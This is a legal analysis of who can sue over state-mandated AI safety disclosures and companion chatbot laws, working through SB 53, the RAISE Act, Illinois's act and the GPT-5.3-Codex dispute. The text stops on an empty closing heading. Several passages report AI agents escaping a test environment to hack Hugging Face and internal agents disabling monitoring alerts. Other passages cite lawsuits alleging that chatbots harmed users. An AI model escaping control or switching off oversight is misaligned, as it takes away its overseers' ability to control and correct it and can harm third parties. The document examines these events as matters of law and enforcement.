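# Private enforcement of mandated AI safety disclosures: who can sue and what they must prove

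## What AI developers must disclose and what a lawsuit over disclosure has to prove

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish documents about the models' dangers and report serious accidents to a state agency. Disclosure duties like these leave a company free to build and sell its product. Food producers, lenders and companies that sell shares have had such duties for decades, and in some of those fields a shopper, borrower or investor can sue when the information is missing or wrong. Under the new AI laws, the state attorney general sues for the penalties. Private enforcement means that someone else brings the case. To sue over an AI safety document, that person must find a law that allows the suit and then prove what that law requires.

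### What the three laws require

The first of these state laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The National Law Review lists it among the laws in force since 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but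 its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The laws cover "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The laws don't cover a firm that only builds an app on another company's model.

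The laws are also narrow in subject, and nearly everything in them concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. These laws do not cover bad medical advice to one patient.

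A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck for the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that neither of those two laws explicitly requires any specific test. A developer must describe its testing, but how much testing it must do remains unclear.

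California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public records requests, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. A private claimant would therefore mostly rely on the framework, the transparency report and, in Illinois, a redacted audit.

### The duties to publish, to be truthful and to follow

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The developer thus has one duty to publish the document on time with the required contents and another to do what the document describes. A separate clause prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it complies with its own framework. The prohibition does not cover statements that were made in good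 faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company can break any one of these duties and keep the other two. The penalty clauses in both the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Senate's engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list failing to publish, misstating and failing to follow as separate violations, as California's does.

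### Who can bring the case

Public enforcement is enforcement by an attorney general, a prosecutor or a regulator. All three states leave it to the attorney general to seek civil penalties over these duties, at up to $1 million for a first violation. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that it tested dangerous models without proper safeguards before some of them broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he relied on a general law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. But attorneys general choose their cases, and a member of the public who thinks a safety report is false cannot make them sue.

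To sue on their own, a private person needs a private right of action. Sometimes the legislature writes one into the statute. New York did so in its false-advertising law, under which anyone "injured by reason of any violation" may sue in their own name. SB 53 also contains one, but only for employees in safety roles. They can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and the judge may award them their lawyers' fees.

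If a statute doesn't say whether private parties can sue, a court may still recognise an implied right, reasoning that lawmakers must have meant the people it protects to be able to enforce it. American judges have grown reluctant to do this and look closely for evidence of what the legislature intended. The AI laws contain little evidence that would help claimants. New York's act says that nothing in it shall "establish, authorize or create" a private right of action, and the engrossed Illinois text has a similar sentence. California's law has no such sentence, but it provides that "only" the Attorney General may recover the penalty. A judge could also infer from the employees' express right to sue that California's legislators deliberately withheld one from everyone else.

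The remaining option is borrowing, in which a claimant sues under another statute that allows private suits, typically a consumer protection statute, and uses the breach of the AI law as the basis of the claim. A sentence denying that the AI law creates a private right clearly blocks a suit under the AI law itself. Its effect on a borrowed suit is less clear, because the right to sue comes from the other statute, and both the California act and the engrossed Illinois text preserve remedies under existing law.

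Congress could override the state disclosure duties that plaintiffs would borrow as the basis for a suit. No federal statute overrode the state AI laws as of late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The pending FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable law in place. If it displaced a state's disclosure duties, a suit based on a breach of those duties would probably fail. An ordinary suit for deceiving customers would be more likely to survive.

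### What the claimant must prove

The claimant has to prove the elements of the claim, which are the separate facts needed to win. Disclosure cases have seven possible elements, and rules differ in how many they require.

*Breach* is the failure to do what the law requires, such as releasing a model without posting a report on the website. *Fault* means that the defendant intended to deceive, was reckless about the truth, or was careless. Lawyers call the first two scienter. *Falsity* means that a statement was untrue or misleading, and a literally true statement can mislead if it leaves out a fact that changes its meaning. *Materiality* means that the statement or omission would matter to a reasonable person's decision, so a statement can be material even if the claimant never read it.

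To prove *reliance*, each claimant must show that they acted on the false statement, or that they would have acted differently had they been given the missing facts. *Causation* is the link between the breach and the loss. In a case about a false statement, reliance is the most direct way to prove that link, but not the only one. For example, a false safety claim might raise a product's price for every buyer, including those who never saw the claim. *Injury* is the loss itself. In AI safety cases it will seldom be physical, since the documents concern disasters that developers are trying to prevent. More often, it will be money spent on a product that the buyer would otherwise have refused or wanted at a lower price. Federal courts have their own injury requirement, called standing, which can stop a case even where the legislature required no proof of loss.

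New York's false-advertising law sets these elements in one sentence. It requires that the claimant was "injured" (injury) "by reason of" (causation) "any violation" (breach). The sentence doesn't mention fault or reliance, but the claimant must still show falsity because it is part of what counts as a violation. Fault affects only the size of the award, which the judge may raise if the defendant acted willfully or knowingly.

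Liability rules for disclosure fall broadly into two types. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove intent, recklessness or carelessness. In its purest form, the claimant only has to prove that the law required a document and that the document is missing or defective. In a deception-based claim, the claimant must prove a false or misleading statement or omission, usually a material one, and in many versions must also prove that they relied on it and suffered a loss.

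### What the claimant can win

An injunction is a court order to do something, such as publish a missing report, or to stop doing something. Damages compensate a loss that the claimant has proved. Statutory damages are a fixed sum per violation, owed without proof of the size of the loss. Restitution makes the defendant return the money it took from the claimant, but does not cover the wider harm that followed. A civil penalty punishes the defendant and normally goes to the state, although some laws give a share to the private party who sued.

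Under the New York provision, as printed in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Business Law* (2026), a claimant can seek an injunction and recover actual damages or $500, whichever is greater. If the violation was willful or knowing, the judge may award up to three times the actual damages, capped at $10,000. The judge may also order the defendant to pay a winning claimant's lawyers' fees, whether or not the violation was willful. A buyer who overpaid by $40 would gain nothing by proving willfulness, because three times $40 is $120, which is less than $500. The $500 minimum and the possible fee award make such a small case worth bringing.

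### Three developers, two kinds of rule

Suppose three large frontier developers each release a model in a state that imposes all three duties. Developer A publishes no transparency report. Developer B publishes one stating that its model gave useful help on 2 of 100 test questions about making a dangerous pathogen, but B's own records show 20. Developer C has published a framework promising that an outside evaluator will test every model before release. C intended to keep that promise when it made it, but the evaluator runs late and C releases the model without the test. Nobody is hurt. A small company has paid each developer $240 for a year's access and now wants to sue all three.

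Under a strict-liability rule, A is the company's easiest target. The company only has to show that A released a new model and that the website carried no report that day, which anyone with a browser could have recorded. It does not matter whether A forgot or decided to keep quiet, or whether the model is actually safe. But a transparency report must also list the languages a model supports, and under a pure strict-liability rule, omitting that list is as much a breach as omitting the pathogen results. Legislators who want to screen out trivial suits have to add a materiality test, a chance to correct the defect, or some limit on who may sue.

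To win against B, the company must show that the published figure differs from the true one, which is in B's files. To get the true figure, it would need a whistleblower, an auditor's finding, or a judge's order to hand over documents. The real state laws are also not fully strict on this point, because they ban only material misstatements and exempt reasonable ones made in good faith. If B's staff copied the wrong number from a spreadsheet, the parties would argue about whether a careful company could have made the same mistake.

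Good intentions are no defence for C, because the good-faith exemption covers statements and not conduct. The company suing C needs the text of the promise and proof that no outside test took place. If C had promised outside testing "where practicable", there might be nothing to enforce. C could also have lawfully changed the promise by publishing the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

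Under a deception rule, B becomes the easier defendant to sue. Its statement was false, and a tenfold error about help with pathogens looks material, though B will reply that a company buying a bookkeeping assistant would not have cared. Reliance is harder to prove, because few customers read a transparency report before subscribing. The claim is strong if the buyer asked for the report during its purchasing checks and chose B because of it, and weak if the buyer learned of the report only after subscribing.

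C mostly escapes a deception claim at first, because its framework accurately described a plan it held, and a broken promise is a lie only if the speaker never meant to keep it. But C's transparency report for the new model must cover outside evaluators and the steps C took under its framework. If C admits there that no outsider tested the model, it has documented its breach of the duty to follow its framework but has deceived nobody. If it claims the test happened, it has made a false statement, as B did.

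Developer A is hard to sue because it published no report, so the company has no false statement to challenge and cannot claim to have relied on one. The company can argue that the silence was a misleading omission, but it must then show what the missing report would have contained and that those facts would have changed its decision to buy. Only A knows what its tests found, and if the results were reassuring, the company would have bought anyway. If A ran no tests, that fact might itself be material, and this is probably the company's best version of the argument. The company could also argue that putting a product on sale implies that the sale is lawful, but a judge would have to treat the act of selling as a statement. If A advertised the model as "rigorously tested", a suit over the advertisement may well succeed, but a developer that made no such claim would be safe from it.

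So a state that relies only on deception claims treats A, which told the public least, more leniently than B, which published a report with a wrong number. New York comes close to this for private claimants. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026) explains that the state's 2026 consumer law lets private people sue only over deceptive acts and reserves claims over unfair and abusive acts for the Attorney General. The Attorney General could try to argue that A's silence was unfair, but A's customer would have to prove that it was deceptive.

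## California's SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws that a developer could have broken so far, because New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had no right to sue, so it made its accusation publicly and left enforcement to the Attorney General. How hard his case would be to prove depends on which duty he says OpenAI breached, because SB 53 sets a different standard for each.

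### What the Attorney General has to prove

Under section 22757.15 of the act, as the California Legislature passed it, a large developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish or send a "compliant document", makes a statement the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

Section 22757.12 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model, and can include it in a system card, the long technical document that developers already publish with new models. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks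 from internal use, every three months by default, which are not made public. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers.

The rule on documents doesn't require proof of any state of mind, so the Attorney General does not have to show that a missing report was deliberate or even careless. The word "compliant" extends the rule to documents that exist but lack a required part. The word doesn't help much against a thin document, though, because a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic and can choose the approach, so even a framework with very lenient thresholds may comply.

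The ban on false statements gives developers more leeway. It covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk, so a blog post or an interview could count. A statement can violate the ban even if nobody believed it or lost money over it. But the ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely believed something no careful company would have believed is still liable, so the Attorney General can win without proving an intent to deceive. The act doesn't specify which side must prove good faith. The committee's analysis lists the exception among the late changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents.

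Section 22757.13 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. Neither deadline starts if the developer never discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline can start earlier, once the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company there can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

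Developer C's case showed that good faith is no defence for failing to follow a framework, and this mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. For the smallest companies that count as large, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a judge would have to decide whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or several.

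### Two gaps in the penalty section

Smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, but the penalty section covers only large ones. For example, a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold and then lies about how much the model helps with pathogens would violate SB 53 but owe no penalty under it.

The other gap concerns who may sue. The word "only" in section 22757.15 reserves the civil penalty for the Attorney General, but the section doesn't mention injunctions, refunds or damages, and section 5(c) preserves remedies under existing law. So that restriction doesn't cover a customer who sues under another statute, most obviously California's Unfair Competition Law, for something other than the penalty.

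Section 5(c) also leaves room for an ordinary injury case in which the plaintiff relies on SB 53 for evidence but not for a cause of action. *SB 53 might actually pass*, a September 2025 issue of the newsletter Transformer, noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what "reasonable care" means in AI development.

### What outsiders and employees can do

Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must set up a way to do so. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The act provides no similar channel for complaints that a transparency report is missing or false, or that a company has ignored its framework. People can send those complaints to the Attorney General, who has no duty under the act to answer. The public can't request the incident reports, but from 2027 the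 office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary.

The employees who can sue under SB 53 are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. A mistaken report is still protected if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" it.

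The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, a judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend the order. These terms are much more favorable than any a customer would get under the theories SB 53 leaves open.

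But the suit concerns how the company treated the employee, and winning it does not make the company publish a missing report or correct a false one. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, who include some of the people who test AI models. Employees whom SB 53 does not protect have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

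### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI judged it good enough at coding to help someone cause serious harm through hacking. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards in case the model itself deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

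OpenAI replied that the model didn't need the extra safeguards. On its reading, they apply only when a high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it has no definitive way to measure that ability and relies on substitute tests while it works on better ones.

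The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

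If the Attorney General had sued, a judge would first have had to interpret the framework. If it requires the safeguards whenever cyber risk is high, OpenAI failed to follow it, and an honest misreading is no defence. If it requires them only when the model is also autonomous, the state would need to prove that the model was autonomous, mostly from OpenAI's own test results and with no agreed way of measuring autonomy. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. California judges can interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the state might ask for the same approach here. But a framework that a company publishes to comply with a statute is not obviously a contract.

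A claim that OpenAI had falsely reported its compliance would be weaker. Even if the company had misread its framework, the statement would be exempt as long as the reading was sincere and reasonable, which is easier to show when the sentence is admittedly ambiguous. The same misreading could therefore breach the duty to follow the framework without breaching the duty to be truthful. Private claimants mostly have to rely on deception laws, which resemble the duty to be truthful, where OpenAI had the better defence.

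OpenAI had nothing to republish if its clarification only explained what the framework had always meant. But if the clarification changed the meaning, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework, and a passage in a safety report may not have been enough. The 30-day period also makes it harder for outsiders to accuse a company promptly, because a release that conflicts with the published framework might comply with a revision the public hasn't yet seen.

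Outsiders could spot a possible breach by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its safety report, but the evidence that would settle the autonomy question is inside the company. Transformer had predicted that catching a company that broke its safety commitments "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up", which was too pessimistic about spotting a possible breach but closer to the truth about proving one.

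Nolan wrote that the GPT-5.3-Codex case could become the first test of SB 53. The Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) nor IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) mentions GPT-5.3-Codex in describing that suit.

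### Why the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), whose office sent the letter, faulted the company for failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, although it looks like the kind of incident the act was meant to cover.

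An event is a critical safety incident under the act if it meets any one of four definitions. One covers unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Another covers loss of control of a frontier model, and OpenAI clearly lost control of its agent. But both definitions require death or bodily injury, and accounts of the attack mention neither.

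A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The July events were of the right kind, since the act's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control, but they were far too small to reach the act's threshold of casualties or property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards that threshold. "Materialization" more naturally means that the disaster itself happened, although someone could argue that a small harm is enough if it came from a risk of a very large one.

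The remaining definition requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. This definition is the closest fit, but the agent's conduct probably doesn't meet the requirement of deception. The agent used stolen credentials on Hugging Face, but the definition concerns deception of OpenAI. Breaking out of a test environment through a software flaw defeats a control without necessarily misleading anyone. The exclusion for tests is less of an obstacle, since a test of hacking ability, for example, is not designed to make a model deceive its developer.

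A later discovery fits better. The Associated Press, citing the state's complaint, reported that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were not in a test, and the oversight they could disable was OpenAI's own. Whether switching off an alert is a deceptive technique, and whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, would still be open to argument.

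These gaps result partly from late bargaining. According to the committee's analysis, amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower provisions still reflect a broader approach, counting the theft of model weights as an incident even if it causes only property damage.

One month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, though it had lobbied against the bill in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Those incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise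 its confidential information.

That wording would have covered the July attack, because it requires neither an injury nor deception of the developer. The request to cover models before release matters less for incident reports than it seems to, because SB 53's four definitions don't depend on whether a model has been released, and the incident reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. None of the changes Constantin describes would let anyone but the state sue. An expert quoted by Fortune also suspected a commercial motive, since heavier duties could hold back OpenAI's competitors.

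### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois act of July 2026 closely follow the text of California's law. Both use its four definitions, so the Hugging Face attack probably would not have triggered their 72-hour deadline either. They differ from California's law, and from each other, mainly in enforcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
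|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Express bar on a private right under the act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clause preserving rights under other laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
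| Employees who suffer retaliation | Can sue under SB 53 | No provision in the act | Protected by the act and by the state's general Whistleblower Act |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Both newer acts also require large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and a state agency can impose penalties of $1,000 a day if the statement is missing or false. In Illinois, the Attorney General can also seek the larger penalties for a missing audit. As in California, the larger penalties apply only to large developers.

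The bars on private suits leave some room for plaintiffs to sue under another law and borrow a violation of the statute as the basis for their claim. Section 1424 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A developer would answer that section 1427 rules out any private right of action "associated with violations of this article", and that a suit borrowing such a violation is in substance that kind of action. The Illinois General Assembly enacted the same two provisions.

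New York's section 1427 also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, injury or damage from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. Because the act itself provides no damages, that clause would be most useful in an injury case under another law, which suggests that legislators expected such cases to go ahead.

Illinois's AI act forbids retaliation against whistleblowers but, unlike California's law, has no detailed rules for an employee's lawsuit. Legislators instead amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, under which employees can already sue, to cover people who report a breach of the AI act. They declined to do anything similar for customers.

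The Illinois audits could change what outsiders can prove. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could examine the autonomy tests that the Midas Project could not. A published finding that a company had departed from its framework would be far better evidence than a comparison of two public documents. But the redactions may remove the most useful details, and only the Attorney General could use the finding to seek a penalty.

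## Companion chatbot laws: private suits for people who were injured

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, shortly after SB 53, but it enforces AI disclosure in the opposite way. It covers companion chatbots, which talk like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. SB 243 sets no penalty for the Attorney General to seek, and instead lets people sue if a breach has injured them. California's 2018 law on bot disclosure gave them no such right (National Law Review, *When AI Feels Human*, 2026). In 2026, California, Washington and Oregon passed more chatbot laws that allow private suits, and all of them require the claimant to have suffered some harm.

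### SB 243: $1,000 for an injured person

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. The operator must also keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish details of the protocol online. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The office will post the data on its website.

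The act covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever their main purpose. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that this definition may cover tutors and general assistants. Customer-service bots are exempt.

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The claimant must prove breach, injury and causation, but not fault, so an operator is liable even if it left out the notice by accident. In a case about a missing AI notice, the claimant must also show that a reasonable person would have been misled. The claimant's own beliefs are irrelevant to that test but matter for causation, because someone who always knew they were talking to software will struggle to trace an injury to the missing notice.

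The act doesn't define "injury in fact". Federal courts use the phrase for a concrete harm to the claimant personally, rather than a grievance that everybody shares. Money spent on a subscription should count, but a few days of embarrassment might not. Claimants must prove a loss even to recover the $1,000 minimum, whereas some older statutes with fixed damages don't require proof of loss.

This makes some of the act's duties hard for anyone to enforce. If an operator never publishes its suicide protocol, its users lose only access to a web page that few would have read. A parent might claim that they would have kept their child off the app if they had seen how weak the protocol was, but they would have to prove both that and that the child came to harm on the app.

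### What Adam's Law changes

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which creates separate rules for companion chatbots that admit users under 18. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy and build specified protections into the product. Larger operators must also pay for independent audits.

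A child who suffers "actual harm" can sue over a breach of the first five protections on that list, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. The five are:

- a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm;
- usage reminders, disclosures a child can understand and similar safeguards;
- default settings that only a parent can change, including a one-hour limit on each session;
- repeated notices that the child is talking to an AI;
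- reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, for example, encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest or telling the child to hide their use of it.

The child can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees and ask for an injunction, but the act sets no fixed sum. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". The act doesn't define that phrase, so the courts will have to decide how demanding it is, according to the legal blog TCPAWorld (2026). The blog also predicts that fee awards will make individual cases more attractive to lawyers. An operator that bans children probably owes none of these protections to a child who gets past the ban.

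The list omits nearly all the duties to produce a document for outsiders, which are the duties that most resemble SB 53's. A child can't sue over a skipped risk assessment, a false child safety policy or an audit that never took place. Public prosecutors enforce these duties, along with the rest of the act, by seeking up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, so they must prove at least negligence to win a penalty. The clause on private suits doesn't mention fault, although a child who sues over the fifth protection must show that the operator's measures were not reasonable. By 2028 the Attorney General must also set up a way for the public to submit complaints about companion chatbots. SB 53 doesn't provide one for complaints about safety documents.

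Adam's Law also bars private suits under California's Unfair Competition Law over breaches of its duties, so a customer can't use that law to enforce the duties that the child's own suit leaves out. Neither SB 243 nor SB 53, which passed in the same two-year session, has such a clause. Someone suing under the Unfair Competition Law over a breach of SB 53 could argue that legislators knew how to block such a suit and chose not to. A judge may give that argument little weight, since legislators wrote the clause a year later and for a different law.

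SB 1119 leaves SB 243's remedy unchanged. It changes one section of the earlier act, deleting the special duties toward users whom the operator knows to be minors. Those duties were to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, to remind the user every three hours to take a break, and to take steps against sexual content. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) correctly describes SB 1119, or Adam's Law, as replacing these duties. Users of any age who suffer "injury in fact" can still sue over violations of the rest of SB 243. Because both acts preserve remedies under other laws, a misled 15-year-old could sue under both. The industry group TechNet raised concerns about this overlap while the bill was pending, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

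Children lost an easier claim in the exchange. A child who did not get the three-hourly reminder could previously claim at least $1,000 for any injury in fact, but will now have to prove actual harm above the new thresholds. There also appears to be a six-month gap between the old protections and the new ones. The deletion has no later date of its own, so it would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, the year after signing, but the new protections don't start until July. Until then, a child would have to rely mainly on the parts of SB 243 that protect users of every age, such as the AI notice and the suicide protocol.

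On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, a social media law that bars platforms from giving users under 16 "addictive" features such as autoplay. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor may enforce it, for up to $25,000 per affected minor if the platform was negligent and $50,000 if it acted knowingly. This restriction is broader than SB 53's, which reserves only the penalty for the Attorney General. A child harmed by autoplay therefore cannot sue under AB 1709, although Adam's Law lets a child harmed by a chatbot sue.

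### Washington and Oregon

Both states' chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) closely resembles SB 243. It requires an AI notice where a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human, and it lets an individual sue after "an ascertainable loss of money or property or other injury in fact". The award is again the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The judge can also grant an injunction, but may refuse to award lawyers' fees. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) says "any user can sue for statutory damages", but only injured users can. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, the law gives the state's Attorney General no enforcement role, so enforcement depends on injured users suing.

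Washington's notice rule is stricter. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires every companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors, even if no user would be misled. A breach automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so a claimant doesn't have to argue that a missing notice was deceptive.

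Injury is harder to prove, because Washington's Consumer Protection Act compensates only harm to a person's business or property, which excludes distress on its own. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* lists the remedies as an injunction, actual damages and, if the judge chooses, an increase to as much as three times the damages, capped at $25,000. The law sets no minimum award, and Gluck suggests that the fixed sums in California and Oregon may create stronger incentives. Washington's Attorney General can also enforce the law, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

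### The suits so far rely on older law

SB 243 has been in force since January 2026, but the prominent chatbot suits filed since then seem to be based on other claims. Watwe's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April an anonymous plaintiff accused OpenAI of feeding a stalker's delusions through ChatGPT. The plaintiff sued for negligence, design defect, failure to warn and breach of the Unfair Competition Law. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports that the parents of a man who died after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom sued for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair business practices. They also relied on state laws against practising medicine without a licence and against implying that an AI is a licensed health provider. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen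 Harm* (2026) describes a third suit, brought by that law firm, which alleges that the companion app Character.AI is defectively designed.

SB 243 offers these plaintiffs little. A $1,000 minimum matters little to a family that has lost a son. A design-defect claim directly addresses what the chatbot wrote, while a claim about the AI notice would raise the question of whether a notice would have changed anything. Some of the conduct may also predate the act. Plaintiffs' lawyers who want fixed sums for many users may find wiretap laws easier to use. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis in which wiretap suits over chatbots grew from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025.

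### A month without the notice

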